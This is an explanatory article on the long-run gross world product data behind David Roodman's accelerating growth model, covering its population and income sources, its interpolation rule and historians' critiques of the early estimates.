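# The gross world product data behind David Roodman's growth model

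## What the series measures and what it is used for

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year, the global equivalent of a country's gross domestic product. Nobody measured it for most of history, so researchers estimate it for a year such as 1500 by multiplying estimates of population and average income. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built a series of this kind that ends in 2019 and fitted an accelerating growth curve to the data from 10,000 BCE onward. If the curve is extrapolated, world output becomes infinite in a median year of 2047. People often cite that year when debating whether artificial intelligence (AI) will cause explosive economic growth.

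The money figures are in 1990 international dollars (also called Geary-Khamis dollars), the unit that the economic historian Angus Maddison used for his estimates of world income. One of these dollars represents what a US dollar bought in the United States in 1990, so the unit corrects for both inflation and price differences between countries. Ordinary exchange rates make poor countries look poorer than they are, because a dollar's worth of local currency buys more food or labour there than it would in a rich country. GWP in 2019 comes to $73.6 trillion in this unit, which differs from official figures in current prices.

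The earliest part of the series rests on very little evidence. Roodman (2020) explains in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, his plain-language companion to the paper, that the figure of $1.6 billion for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people times $400 a year, Maddison's value for a subsistence income. The table shows GWP at six dates. Its last column, calculated from the GWP figures, gives the average time output took to double since the date in the row above.

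| Year | Population (million) | Income per person (1990 $) | GWP (billion 1990 $) | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 400 | 1.6 | |
| 1 CE | 168 | 467 | 78.4 | about 1,800 years |
| 1500 | 438 | 625 | 274 | about 830 years |
| 1820 | 1,042 | 712 | 741 | about 220 years |
| 1950 | 2,528 | 2,104 | 5,318 | about 46 years |
| 2019 | 7,620 | 9,663 | 73,640 | about 18 years |

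Until 1820, nearly all growth in gross world product came from rising population. Population grew about 260-fold between the first date and 1820, while income per person did not even double. After 1820, population grew about sevenfold and income per person nearly fourteenfold. Doubling times fall throughout the table, both before and after 1820, and the growth equation is meant to capture this steady acceleration.

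### The growth equation

Write *y* for GWP. In its simplest form the equation is

growth rate of *y* = *s* × *y*^*B*

The growth rate here is the percentage by which output rises in a year. The constant *s* sets the general pace. The exponent *B*, the scale effect, determines how strongly the growth rate rises with the size of the economy.

If *B* is 0, the growth rate is *s* whatever the economy's size, because anything to the power 0 is 1. The economy then grows exponentially, like a savings account at fixed interest. If *B* is 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 is about halfway between. At that value, an economy growing at 1 percent a year would grow at about 3.5 percent once it was ten times larger, because 10 to the power 0.55 is about 3.5. Growth with *B* above 0 is superexponential. Some authors call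 all such growth hyperbolic, while others use that word only when *B* is near 1.

Any *B* above 0 leads to infinity on a definite date because each doubling of the economy takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. If *B* is 1 and the economy has just taken 100 years to double, it now grows twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 50 years, the one after that 25, then 12.5, and so on. The doublings never end, but their total time, 100 + 50 + 25 + …, never exceeds 200 years. With *B* at 0.55, each doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the one before, and the whole sequence fits into about 315 years. A smaller *B* above 0 makes the total longer but still finite. At *B* = 0, every doubling takes the same time, so the total is infinite and there is no such date.

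In the calculus version of the argument, the time left until infinity is 1 divided by (*B* × the current growth rate).

Roodman's full model adds depreciation (a constant proportional loss as skills fade and equipment wears out) and random shocks, which represent events such as plagues, wars or a lucky early invention. Because of the shocks, the model produces a range of possible histories. The explosion year he reports, when output becomes infinite, is the median across those histories.

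This would be mere curve-fitting without a reason for a bigger economy to grow faster. The usual explanation is that ideas can be shared. One farmer's use of a plough keeps other farmers from using it, but any number of them can use the idea of a plough at once, so a discovery anywhere can raise output everywhere, and a larger or richer world can make more discoveries. Roodman illustrates this with a toy economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If every input doubles, the extra labour, capital and skills double output, and the extra technology doubles it again, to 4 units. There is now four times as much to reinvest, so in the next generation each input triples, from 2 units to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

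Standard growth theory avoids this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate. In the model that Robert Solow published in the 1950s, that rate does not depend on how large or rich the economy is, and it keeps the whole system growing steadily. Roodman objects that such a model assumes steady growth rather than explaining it. His objection seems right as far as it goes, but the standard theory is supported by the record of the United States, where income per person has grown by about 1.7 percent a year since 1820 with remarkably little sign of speeding up. Roodman concedes that his approach fits that record poorly. He knows of no explanation for it as simple as the one for acceleration, and he leaves open whether the last two centuries are a pause in the acceleration or a lasting change.

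Ideas may also be getting harder to find. Sustaining progress in computer chips, for instance, costs more and more. That alone does not stop growth from accelerating, because the resources for research have grown too. In the model, output growth can still speed up while each unit of research spending achieves less.

### From population to world output

The equation is older than any long series for GWP. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a version of it for population in *Science*. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years. Their estimate of *B* was close to 1, and the fitted equation projected that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

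That day has now passed. The UN (2024) estimated that the world's population was 8.2 billion in 2024 and would peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Its projection for 1 July 2026, reproduced in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), is 8.30 billion.

The exact date in von Foerster's forecast, November 13, 2026, was never serious. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper's own margin of error was five and a half years either way. Even with that margin, which runs to 2032, population is growing far too slowly for the forecast to hold. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the formula had population doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The actual growth rate for 2026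 is about 0.83 percent, at which doubling would take more than eighty years.

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that von Foerster's formula gave fairly accurate population totals through the 1980s and began to falter only around 1993. The population growth rate, however, peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and then fell by half. Cohen says the formula failed because von Foerster made no allowance for people choosing to have fewer children. This is an awkward precedent for Roodman's work, because a curve of the same family fit two thousand years of data well and still went wrong within a few decades of publication. Roodman says the episode should make forecasters humble. He also points out that output growth has not slowed as much as population growth, partly because poorer countries such as China have been catching up, although that process will also end.

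Later authors extended the data further back in time, then moved from population to economic output. In 1993, Michael Kremer used population figures reaching back a million years and linked the acceleration in growth to a theory in which more people make more inventions. Brad De Long produced the first GWP series of that length in 1998. In 2000, Robin Hanson described world output as a sequence of exponential growth phases, each faster than the last, instead of the single accelerating curve the others had used.

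Roodman continued this work with a model that builds chance into the growth process. He preferred GWP to population because he thinks output better indicates a society's capacity to innovate. His own series also goes back a million years, but he preferred to begin in 10,000 BCE because the older numbers are even more conjectural and he doubts that one equation can hold both before and after language evolved.

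### The purpose of the study and the meaning of 2047

Roodman did the work at Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. It funded causes as different as farm animal welfare, pandemic preparedness and AI safety, and choosing among them required a view on how different the future might be from the present. Preparing for radical change looks like a better use of money if growth has long tended to accelerate than if it will stay at a few percent a year.

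Roodman distinguishes between an inside and an outside view of future growth, terms he takes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The inside view is based on the particulars of the case, here slowing population growth and steady growth in the leading economies, which suggest that world growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less. The outside view is based only on how often and by how much growth has changed in the past. Roodman wanted to work out the outside view as carefully as the data allow and compare it with the inside view, without assuming that the outside view is more reliable.

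In Roodman's preferred fit, to data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, *B* is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. The median explosion year is 2047, with a 95 percent confidence range of 16 years on either side, and the probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. That probability is not a realistic estimate, because it assumes the equation is right, and the chance that the equation is wrong is surely far larger than 1 in 10^69.

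With output in billions of dollars, the fitted value of *s* is 0.000147, and the simple equation gives a growth rate of about 7 percent a year at the 2019 level of GWP. The time until output becomes infinite is then one divided by (0.55 × 0.07), or about 26 years, which lands in the mid-2040s, close to the full model's median of 2047. But GWP in the series rose by 2.9 percent between 2018 and 2019, and at that rate the same formula gives about 63 years. The model's date is so near because of the long-run data, not recent growth, which is less than half the rate the curve gives. Roodman reports this mismatch, noting that growth since 1960 has not accelerated as much as the model predicts.

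Roodman also does not believe that output will become infinite. He sees an infinity in a model as a sign that someone has pushed the model beyond the conditions in which it works, and that something it leaves out has begun to matter. He suggests that one such omission may be the time it takes people to adopt inventions. The model treats innovation as a stream of infinitely small steps that spread around the world instantly, but delays in adoption are enough to prevent a true infinity. Output could still increase enormously despite these delays, and Roodman names AI as the most plausible channel for such an increase. The model also keeps investment rates fixed, although people change their behaviour when circumstances change, and it leaves out the limited flow of energy on which all production depends.

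Roodman added natural resources to a simulated economy to see what such a limit could do, treating them as a stock that sunlight slowly renews and production depletes. Growth still accelerated, and it took off about a thousand years earlier than without the resources. Then the boom used up the stock and output fell to zero. Roodman hopes this scenario is unrealistic, not least because people in the simulation cannot react to events. Still, it illustrates how he reads the infinity in his model. He takes it as evidence that the human economy is unstable, liable to shoot up or collapse, and less likely to settle into steady growth than economists usually suppose.

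## Building the series from population and income per person

The population figures in Roodman's series come from four sources that cover successive periods. The figures for income per person come mostly from Maddison, who has only two estimates before 1500. Most of the rest are calculated with an interpolation rule.

### Population

The oldest figures come from the ecologist Edward Deevey, who published a rough history of human numbers in *Scientific American* in 1960. He put the population at 125,000 in 1 million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. For 300,000 BCE, he assumed 0.012 people per square kilometre across 85 million square kilometres of inhabited land, which gives about 1 million. Roodman's preferred fit excludes these three points.

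In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson dismissed Deevey's numbers as "forty year old speculations" and replaced them with two newer estimates. John Hawks and colleagues inferred from genetic evidence that about 10,000 people were alive around 2 million BCE. Kenneth Weiss estimated that there were half a million people at some time between 1 million and 500,000 BCE.

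Roodman kept Deevey's figures because he doubted that the replacements were any better. Genetic evidence indicates how many people bred and left descendants alive today, and the total population may have been much larger. Weiss had multiplied density by area, as Deevey did, and apparently miscalculated. An area of 34.5 million square kilometres at 0.28 people per square kilometre gives 9.65 million people, about nineteen times the half million he printed. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained an error. The corrected figure is also implausible, because it is more than twice the population the series has for 10,000 BCE, hundreds of thousands of years later.

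The population figures from 10,000 BCE to 1400 CE come from the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. Roodman chose it because it has more observations before the Common Era than any rival source. Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, called its estimates the most detailed and best documented, although other scholars have criticised them. Kremer (1993) explains in *Population Growth and Technological Change* that for dates after 200 BCE, McEvedy and Jones added up other authors' regional estimates, which rest mainly on historical records such as Roman and Chinese censuses. For earlier dates, which include the seven data points from 10,000 to 500 BCE, they relied on archaeology and anthropology instead.

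Researchers often cite Kremer's population series, but it is compiled from much the same sources as Roodman's. Kremer used Deevey before 10,000 BCE, McEvedy and Jones from then until 1900, mainly United Nations yearbooks from 1920, and an almanac for 1990. He preferred McEvedy and Jones to other long series because their work was the most recent and had the most data points, at regular intervals. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) takes its population figures from Kremer, as does De Long's GWP series. Where these series agree with Roodman's on ancient populations, it is mostly because they all rely on McEvedy and Jones.

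Joining sources can also create false changes in growth, because if one source's estimates are consistently higher than another's, the difference appears as growth or decline where they meet. Kremer avoided this between 25,000 and 10,000 BCE by calculating growth from Deevey's figures at both ends, which gave 0.0031 percent a year. Roodman's table follows Deevey's 3.34 million with McEvedy and Jones's 4 million, which implies only 0.0012 percent. The preferred fit excludes that join but includes one with a smaller discrepancy between 1400 and 1500, where the source changes from McEvedy and Jones to Maddison. Maddison puts the population in 1500 at 438 million, compared with Kremer's 425 million, which raises growth over the century from 21 percent to 25 percent.

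Maddison supplies population from 1500 to 2010, and the UN's 2019 estimates supply the years after that.

HYDE, a database of past population and land use built by Kees Klein Goldewijk and colleagues and used by climate modellers, was a more finely spaced alternative. It gives population for the whole world, place by place and at even intervals. Roodman found that its pre-modern values combine McEvedy and Jones, Maddison, and a history by Massimo Livi-Bacci that appears to copy an earlier author. He saw no sign that HYDE adds new information about world totals. It mainly adds interpolation, which suits a climate model that needs a number for every place and date, but can distort a growth model's estimates. If historians have population estimates for two dates a thousand years apart, and someone fills in every century between them at a constant growth rate, a growth model would treat the result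 as ten periods of perfectly steady growth, although the evidence covers only one.

In *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, Newberry also found HYDE essentially identical to McEvedy and Jones for the earlier periods, but slightly preferred HYDE because its figures for recent decades are better. That advantage matters little to Roodman, who has other sources for those decades. He takes only the error margins from HYDE and uses them to give uncertain data points less weight.

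### Income per person

Income per person is harder to estimate than population, and the usual sources for it do not go back as far. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2025), a standard reference series, starts in 1 CE and relies on Maddison's work for its historical part. Anyone estimating GWP for an earlier date has to assume an income per person.

Maddison estimated world income for the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700, 1820, 1870 and 1913, and for more recent years. He warned that the estimates before 1820 rest on weaker documentation and more conjecture. He looked for indirect signs of income, such as the share of people living in towns of more than 10,000, because a growing urban share suggests that farmers are producing a larger surplus. In western Europe that share rose from almost nothing in 1000 to 10.6 percent in 1800, while in China it rose only from 3 to 3.8 percent.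 For other places he assumed a figure. A review of his 2001 book, *The World Economy*, quotes several examples, including an income of about $400 from the first century onward in the Americas and the area of the former Soviet Union. So even the anchor years, for which Roodman has a source or an explicit assumption, are partly guesswork.

For 10,000 BCE and earlier, Roodman uses Maddison's subsistence income of $400. Most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800, so average income cannot have been far from the minimum.

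Connections' *A. Maddison*, a review of Maddison's later book *Contours of the World Economy*, calls the $400 minimum extraordinarily low. The reviewer calculates that $400 a year would buy about 0.7 kilograms of white bread a day, at the 1990 American price of $1.55 a kilogram, and nothing else. If Maddison had set subsistence at $700, the reviewer adds, he would have found no growth in income between 1 CE and 1820. A $700 minimum would also raise GWP in 10,000 BCE from $1.6 billion to $2.8 billion.

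From 1500 onward, Roodman adjusts Maddison's income figures using revisions for western Europe by Jutta Bolt and Jan Luiten van Zanden, who drew on newer research into living standards there. They did not publish a new world total, so he inserts their European figures into Maddison's world estimates. This raises world income per person in 1500 from $566 to $625.

For the years after 2010, Roodman extends the series with growth rates from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). These rates are for total output, so he divides GWP by population to get income per person. In 2011, for example, GWP rises by 4.3 percent to $56.0 trillion, and dividing by 6,956 million people gives $8,051 per person.

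The full set of sources is as follows.

| Years | Population | Income per person |
|---|---|---|
| Before 10,000 BCE | Deevey | $400, Maddison's subsistence level |
| 10,000 BCE | McEvedy and Jones | $400, Maddison's subsistence level |
| 5000 BCE to 1400 CE | McEvedy and Jones | Maddison for 1 and 1000 CE, interpolation for all other dates |
| 1500 to 2010 | Maddison | Maddison, with Bolt and van Zanden's revisions for western Europe |
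| 2011 to 2019 | UN | Extended with IMF growth rates |

Roodman does not interpolate incomes after 1500. His table has populations for 1900 and 1920 but no incomes, so those two years have no GWP figure.

### The interpolation rule

Roodman has population estimates for many more dates before 1500 than he has income estimates. He fills the gaps by assuming that the logarithm of income moves in proportion to the logarithm of population between one anchor year and the next. For example, if population has made half of its proportional rise between two anchor years, he assumes income has made half of its own.

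In 1000 BCE, for example, the population was 50 million. The anchor years on either side are 10,000 BCE, with 4 million people and an income of $400 per person, and 1 CE, with 168 million people and an income of $467 per person.

1. Population rises 42-fold between the anchor years, from 4 million to 168 million. By 1000 BCE it has risen 12.5-fold, from 4 million to 50 million.
2. The share of the rise completed is log 12.5 ÷ log 42, which is 0.676.
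3. Income rises by a factor of 467 ÷ 400, or 1.1675, between the anchor years. Completing 0.676 of that rise means multiplying $400 by 1.1675^0.676, or about 1.11, which gives $444.
4. GWP is 50 million × $444, or $22.2 billion.

Interpolating by date would have given a slightly higher income for 1000 BCE, about $460. That year is nine-tenths of the way from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE, so income would have completed nine-tenths of its rise.

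Roodman thinks his rule makes some sense because population and income have risen together over the long term. But the anchor years determine how strongly they move together, and whether they move in the same direction at all. Before 1 CE, each doubling of population raises income by about 3 percent. Between 1 and 1000 CE, Maddison's income estimate falls from $467 to $453 while population grows, so the rule makes income fall as population rises. Between 1000 and 1500, each doubling of population raises income by about 56 percent. The European revisions account for part of that 56 percent. With Maddison's original $566 for 1500, the rule would put income in 1300 at about $519 instead of $551.

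The rule also prevents income per person from changing when population does not. The series has 190 million people in 200, 400 and 500 CE, so income per person is $463 and GWP is $88.0 billion at all three dates. The series omits any rise or fall in living standards over those three centuries.

The interpolation rule has a worse problem with the Black Death, the plague that reached Europe in the 1340s. The plague killed about a third of Europe's people, and historians think that average income there rose afterwards, partly because the survivors had more land each. Thomas Malthus's theory of population predicts this, because when land is limited, fewer people means more for each. The interpolation rule instead makes income per person fall when population falls. World population drops from 360 million in 1300 to 350 million in 1400, so income per person drops from $551 to $541. Roodman acknowledges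 this flaw.

Its effect on GWP is probably small. In the series, output falls by about 4 percent over the century, from $198 billion to $190 billion. If world income per person had instead risen by 3 percent, to $567, output would not have fallen.

### De Long's method

Roodman's interpolated incomes depend on the size of the population, whereas those in De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998) depend on how fast the population was growing.

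De Long started from Maddison's estimates of world income per person since 1820. From the early nineteenth century until roughly the Second World War, income and population growth rose closely together. Each additional percentage point of annual population growth was associated with $1,165 more income per person, and this linear relationship accounted for about 84 percent of the variation in income. De Long interpreted it as Malthusian, with population growing faster the further people are above subsistence. If so, an ancient population's growth rate can be used to estimate how well its people lived.

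De Long's line gives an income per person of $340 for 1 million BCE, when population hardly grew. Around 1 CE, population growth in his data averages 0.055 percent a year, which adds $64 (0.055 × $1,165), for a total of $404. Maddison's figure for 1 CE is $467.

De Long then also adjusted for new goods. William Nordhaus had argued in 1997 that standard measures of growth miss much of the benefit of new products. De Long estimated that three-quarters of world spending in his day went on kinds of goods unknown in 1800, which suggested that the range of goods had grown fourfold. In some economic models, real output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of goods available. He therefore multiplied the growth in income since 1800 by an extra factor of four, though he admitted that this choice was somewhat arbitrary.

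His "preferred" column includes this adjustment and his "ex-Nordhaus" column leaves it out. Both are in 1990 dollars and agree in 1990, so the extra growth makes past incomes lower in the preferred column. Before 1800, they are a little over a quarter of those in the other column. The table compares both columns with Roodman's figures, giving income per person in 1990 dollars and GWP in billions.

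| Year | Income, Roodman | Income, ex-Nordhaus | Income, preferred | GWP, Roodman | GWP, ex-Nordhaus | GWP, preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 400 | 344 | 93 | 1.6 | 1.38 | 0.37 |
| 1 CE | 467 | 404 | 109 | 78.4 | 68.7 | 18.5 |
| 1500 | 625 | 512 | 138 | 274 | 218 | 58.7 |

Roodman's GWP is 14 to 26 percent higher than the ex-Nordhaus figure at these dates, and more than four times the preferred figure. But growth from 10,000 BCE to 1500 is similar in all three series, with output rising about 170-fold in Roodman's and about 160-fold in both of De Long's. The new-goods adjustment changes growth after 1500. Between 1500 and 2000, output rises about 134-fold in Roodman's series, 176-fold in the ex-Nordhaus series and 700-fold in the preferred one.

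Roodman objects to both parts of De Long's method. His main objection to the backward projection is that the relationship comes from the wrong period. In a Malthusian world, population growth eventually uses up any gain in income and pushes people back towards subsistence. The world was escaping that trap in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, so a pattern from those years may not describe earlier millennia.

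He also found problems in the calculation. Some of the incomes in the regression are themselves filled-in values, including those for 1800, 1850 and 1940. De Long also measured population growth over periods of different lengths, from the fifty years after 1800 to the five years after 1960. For dates before 1800, he smoothed growth by averaging three neighbouring periods without allowing for their length, so the average for 1 CE gives the 13 years from 1 to 14 CE as much weight as the two centuries on either side.

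In the ex-Nordhaus column, income per person rises from $331 in 1300 to $476 in 1400, as historians expect for Europe after the Black Death. But the 1300 figure is low partly because of the smoothing, which includes the fall in population between 1340 and 1400, and so the plague deaths, in the average for 1300.

Roodman also compares De Long's results with the estimates Maddison later published for the years before 1820. Maddison's estimates of income per person fall from $467 in 1 CE to $453 in 1000, then rise to $566 by 1500. De Long's rise from $404 to $494 over the first thousand years, but only to $512 over the next five hundred. Because Maddison's early figures are partly guesswork, this disagreement is weak evidence that De Long is wrong.

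Roodman made no adjustment for new goods. He notes that the quality and variety of products also improved in many places between 800 and 1800, but he could not measure those gains, and adjusting only for the period after 1800 makes growth look more sudden than it was. Newberry, who prefers the ex-Nordhaus column to De Long's other estimates, also finds the factor of four arbitrary. De Long had supported it by saying how unhappy he would be with his present income if he could buy only things made before 1800. Newberry replies that a fair comparison would give De Long the memories of someone who grew up around then, who would not miss what they had never known.

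### How much of the early series is interpolated

The series has 21 data points from 10,000 BCE to 1400. Only three (10,000 BCE, 1 CE and 1000 CE) are anchor years, and the other 18 have interpolated incomes. The preferred fit uses 36 data points, so half of them depend on interpolation. This seems inconsistent with Roodman's complaint that HYDE's interpolations add false information. His defence would have to be that he interpolates only income per person, and only at dates for which he has a population estimate.

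Income per person matters less to the series than population. Between 10,000 BCE and 1500 CE, population rises about 110-fold and income per person by a factor of only 1.56. Measured in logarithms, so that the two contributions add up to the whole, population accounts for about 91 percent of the growth in GWP. Up to 1000 CE, income contributes only about 3 percent of the growth, so the accuracy of the series depends mainly on McEvedy and Jones's population estimates. Between 1000 and 1500, income contributes 39 percent, and the result depends heavily on Maddison's income figure for 1500 and the European revisions to it.

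## Checking the early estimates

The population figures matter most to the early series. In *Atlas of World Population History*, McEvedy and Jones (1978) acknowledged that theirs were rough, writing that "we haven't just pulled figures out of the sky. Well, not often." They believed that scattered evidence and common sense could usually fix an ancient population to within a factor of ten. They left most of their doubts out of the text because they thought words like "maybe" and "perhaps" made tedious reading.

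### Evidence on population

The best evidence of a past population is a count that officials made at the time. Rome and ancient China took censuses, but such counts are rare. After the Domesday Book, a survey of England for King William I in 1086, England went 700 years without another full count, according to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. Tax records fill some of the gaps, but they usually list households or taxpayers, so historians have to guess how many people each entry represents. Most countries held their first modern census in the nineteenth century or later.

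Historians can estimate past populations by working backwards from a good census, subtracting births and adding deaths, with an allowance for migration. This requires records of births and deaths that few countries have. E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield used the method for England, from the census of 1841 back to 1541.

For most of the world before 1500, the remaining method is to multiply an area of land by the number of people it could support. McEvedy and Jones used this method to reach their estimate of 4 million people in 10,000 BCE. They began with an earlier human species, *Homo erectus*, whose range they estimated at 68 million square kilometres. They assumed that a quarter of this was habitable and that every 10 square kilometres of habitable land held one person, which gives 1.7 million. To get that density, they started with the density of gorillas, about one per square kilometre,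 and divided it by ten because early humans also ate meat and land feeds far fewer meat-eaters. They found support for the result in the densities of modern hunter-gatherers, especially Aboriginal Australians.

Later, humans spread into the colder north, Australia and the Americas, roughly doubling their territory, and the climate improved. McEvedy and Jones therefore somewhat more than doubled the 1.7 million. If half the original range had been habitable instead of a quarter, the same steps would give about 8 million. They noted that three other estimates for 10,000 BCE had lower limits of 1, 2 and 5 million and a shared upper limit of 10 million.

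### The figures from 10,000 to 400 BCE

The country graphs in the atlas begin in 400 BCE, so even less evidence supports the world totals before that date. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) described a hobby project examining the sources for premodern growth. He concluded that Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE, which Roodman also uses, appear to derive from "a single speculative paragraph" in an older book.

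The most likely source of the early population series is a paragraph in the atlas's closing global overview. In it, McEvedy and Jones wrote that population grew by nearly 50 percent between 5000 and 4000 BCE and roughly doubled in each of the next three millennia. Around 1000 BCE the doubling time fell from 1,000 years to 500, and the total passed 100 million in 500 BCE. Working backwards from that 100 million with those growth rates nearly reproduces the series.

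| Year | Calculated from the paragraph (million) | Population in the series (million) |
|---|---|---|
| 5000 BCE | 4.2 | 5 |
| 4000 BCE | 6.3 | 7 |
| 3000 BCE | 12.5 | 14 |
| 2000 BCE | 25 | 27 |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 50 |
| 500 BCE | 100 | 100 |

Garfinkel's description is a little harsh, because the atlas also has some prehistoric figures for individual continents, though these look much the same. Europe's population doubles from 5 million in 2000 BCE to 10 million in 1000 BCE, then doubles again to 20 million by 400 BCE. McEvedy and Jones marked the world growth rates "according to us" and called the details, though not the overall picture, disputable.

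These six dates and 10,000 BCE supply seven of the 36 data points in Roodman's preferred fit. The acceleration they show is a numerical version of McEvedy and Jones's account of how farming and then iron changed the world.

### Guinnane's critique of the atlas

Many of the later figures are also weak. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), Timothy Guinnane, an economic historian at Yale, went through the atlas country by country and concluded that most of the atlas's figures before 1500 are little more than guesses. The paper, published in the *Journal of Economic History* in 2023, mainly criticizes economists who use the atlas to compare countries.

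McEvedy and Jones give populations for Burma back to 400 BCE, but the only counts they mention are a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onward. They found no useful data for Afghanistan before the twentieth century and suggested comparing it with Iran. Their estimates for Afghanistan are half of Iran's at every date before 1900. Across the atlas, 35 percent of countries exactly double in population between 1 and 1000 CE, which is hard to believe.

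The atlas also leaves out research done since 1978. In 1981, Wrigley and Schofield published their reconstruction of England's population. They found that the population of England and Wales shrank by 0.07 percent a year between 1650 and 1700, while the atlas has it growing by 0.26 percent a year. From 1700 to 1750 they found growth of 0.26 percent a year, compared with 0.10 percent in the atlas. If the atlas is wrong about the direction of change in one of the best-documented countries in the world, its figures for other countries deserve little trust over periods as short as fifty years.

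Guinnane's third complaint concerns rounding. McEvedy and Jones rounded populations below 1 million to the nearest 100,000, those between 1 and 10 million to the nearest 250,000, and so on up to the nearest 5 million for populations above 100 million, so the size of the error depends on the size of the population. Economists often assume that errors in their data are random and unrelated to the true values, because the statistical effects of such errors are fairly well understood. Growth rates are least reliable when a country crosses from one rounding rule to another. Portugal's population rises from 900,000 in 1400 to 1.25 million in 1500, an increase of 39 percent. Guinnane calculates that the unrounded increase could be anything from 19 to 58 percent.

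Guinnane's most serious objection is that McEvedy and Jones often inferred a population from their idea of the economy. They wrote, for example, that estimates for Poland before the fourteenth century rest only on general ideas about likely densities. Using such figures to study how population and growth affect each other is circular. Suppose a historian believes that iron tools made populations grow faster, and so chooses numbers that rise faster after 1000 BCE. A researcher who fits an equation to those numbers will find that growth sped up as population rose, whether or not it did. As Guinnane told the Long Now Foundation, "all you get back from the econometric model is the assumption" that McEvedy and Jones made.

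### From country figures to world totals

Roodman uses only world totals, so some of these problems hardly affect him. Rounding a total of 170 million to the nearest 5 million changes it by at most 1.5 percent. Rounding affects growth rates a little more when population is nearly flat. The atlas shows world population growing from 190 to 200 million in the sixth century, a rise of 5 percent, but rounding alone could put the rise anywhere from about 3 to 8 percent.

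Guinnane also criticises economists who split the atlas's regions into modern countries and treat each country as a separate piece of evidence. One study, for instance, turned the atlas's 12 African regions into 52 countries, but Roodman does nothing of this kind.

Adding countries together can also cancel errors. If 100 countries of equal size each had an independent error of 50 percent, their total would typically be off by only about 5 percent. Errors cancel less in the real total because a few large populations, above all those of China and India, dominate it, and because the errors are not independent. When McEvedy and Jones copied one country's growth to its neighbours, they also copied any error in it, which would push all those estimates in the same direction.

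The guesswork and circularity therefore carry over to the world totals, and McEvedy and Jones also applied similar reasoning to the totals directly. They put world population in 1 CE at 170 million, while the five other sources they quoted averaged close to 300 million. They defended their lower figure mainly with their study of the Roman world, where they thought the evidence had turned against high estimates. But they added that the lower figure better fitted the exponential curve that, in their view, everyone agreed best described population growth.

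That second argument is a poor reason to choose data that Roodman uses to find the shape of the curve. It does not clearly favour his result, because a strictly exponential curve has a scale effect of zero, though McEvedy and Jones may have meant only that the curve gets steeper. The estimate for 1 CE affects whether population rose or fell over the next millennium. Given their estimate of 270 million people in 1000, population grew by nearly 60 percent if it was 170 million in 1 CE, but fell by 10 percent if it was 300 million.

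### Agreement among sources

Roodman notes that published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30 percent for the same date. He also notes that the researchers copied, adjusted and extended one another's figures, which makes the agreement less reassuring than if they had worked separately. De Long made the same point when he chose his own population data, observing that agreement among the estimates did not make them correct. Some estimates also differ by much more than 30 percent. The usual 300 million for 1 CE is 76 percent higher than McEvedy and Jones's figure, and De Long mentions an estimate for around 5000 BCE that is about eight times as high as the others.

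Newberry traced several of the sources and found that many recent estimates contain figures 40 to 100 years old. McEvedy and Jones relied heavily on a book from 1948. Jean-Noël Biraben, whose estimates are often used as an alternative to theirs, wrote that he had neither the means nor the time to go over the existing records. He collected published figures for each country, drew a curve through them and extended it into the past. The demographer John Durand graded Colin Clark's rival estimates from A to D. Most got a D, meaning they were based on an assumed growth rate rather than data for the place and time.

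Guinnane observes that some economists cite a US Census Bureau summary as if it endorsed McEvedy and Jones's population atlas. The Bureau notes only that the atlas's world totals are close to earlier ones, and Guinnane attributes most of that closeness to McEvedy and Jones having taken the earlier totals into account. A second or third source that gives the same number therefore adds little evidence that the number is right.

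### How large the errors might be

Roodman weights each data point by the error range that the HYDE database gives for its date. If *h* is the range as a fraction (0.25 for 25 percent), the weight is 1 ÷ (1 + 2*h*²).

| Year | HYDE error range | Weight in Roodman's fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | ±100% | 0.33 |
| 1 CE | ±75% | 0.47 |
| 1700 | ±25% | 0.89 |
| 1900 | ±5% | 0.995 |

The ranges are themselves judgements, based partly on the literature and partly on their authors' opinion. The authors said the ranges should be "treated with care" and did not say how likely the truth is to fall inside them. The passage Newberry quotes from the authors gives 95 percent for 10,000 BCE, slightly less than the 100 percent Roodman uses, which taken literally would allow a population of zero.

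The upper end of the range for 1 CE is also more believable than the lower end. Applied to the 168 million in Roodman's series, the range runs from 42 million to 294 million. The upper end is close to the 300 million that other authors preferred. The lower end is below McEvedy and Jones's estimate of 46 million for the Roman Empire alone in 200 CE. HYDE's ranges are best read as a rough ranking of dates by uncertainty.

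Roodman's weights also depend on the assumption that the error at each date is independent of the error at the date before, and Guinnane's critique undermines that assumption. If McEvedy and Jones fitted the whole ancient series to one story about technology, the errors are correlated. Giving all the early points less weight reduces their influence but does not correct a mistake in the story.

### Income per person

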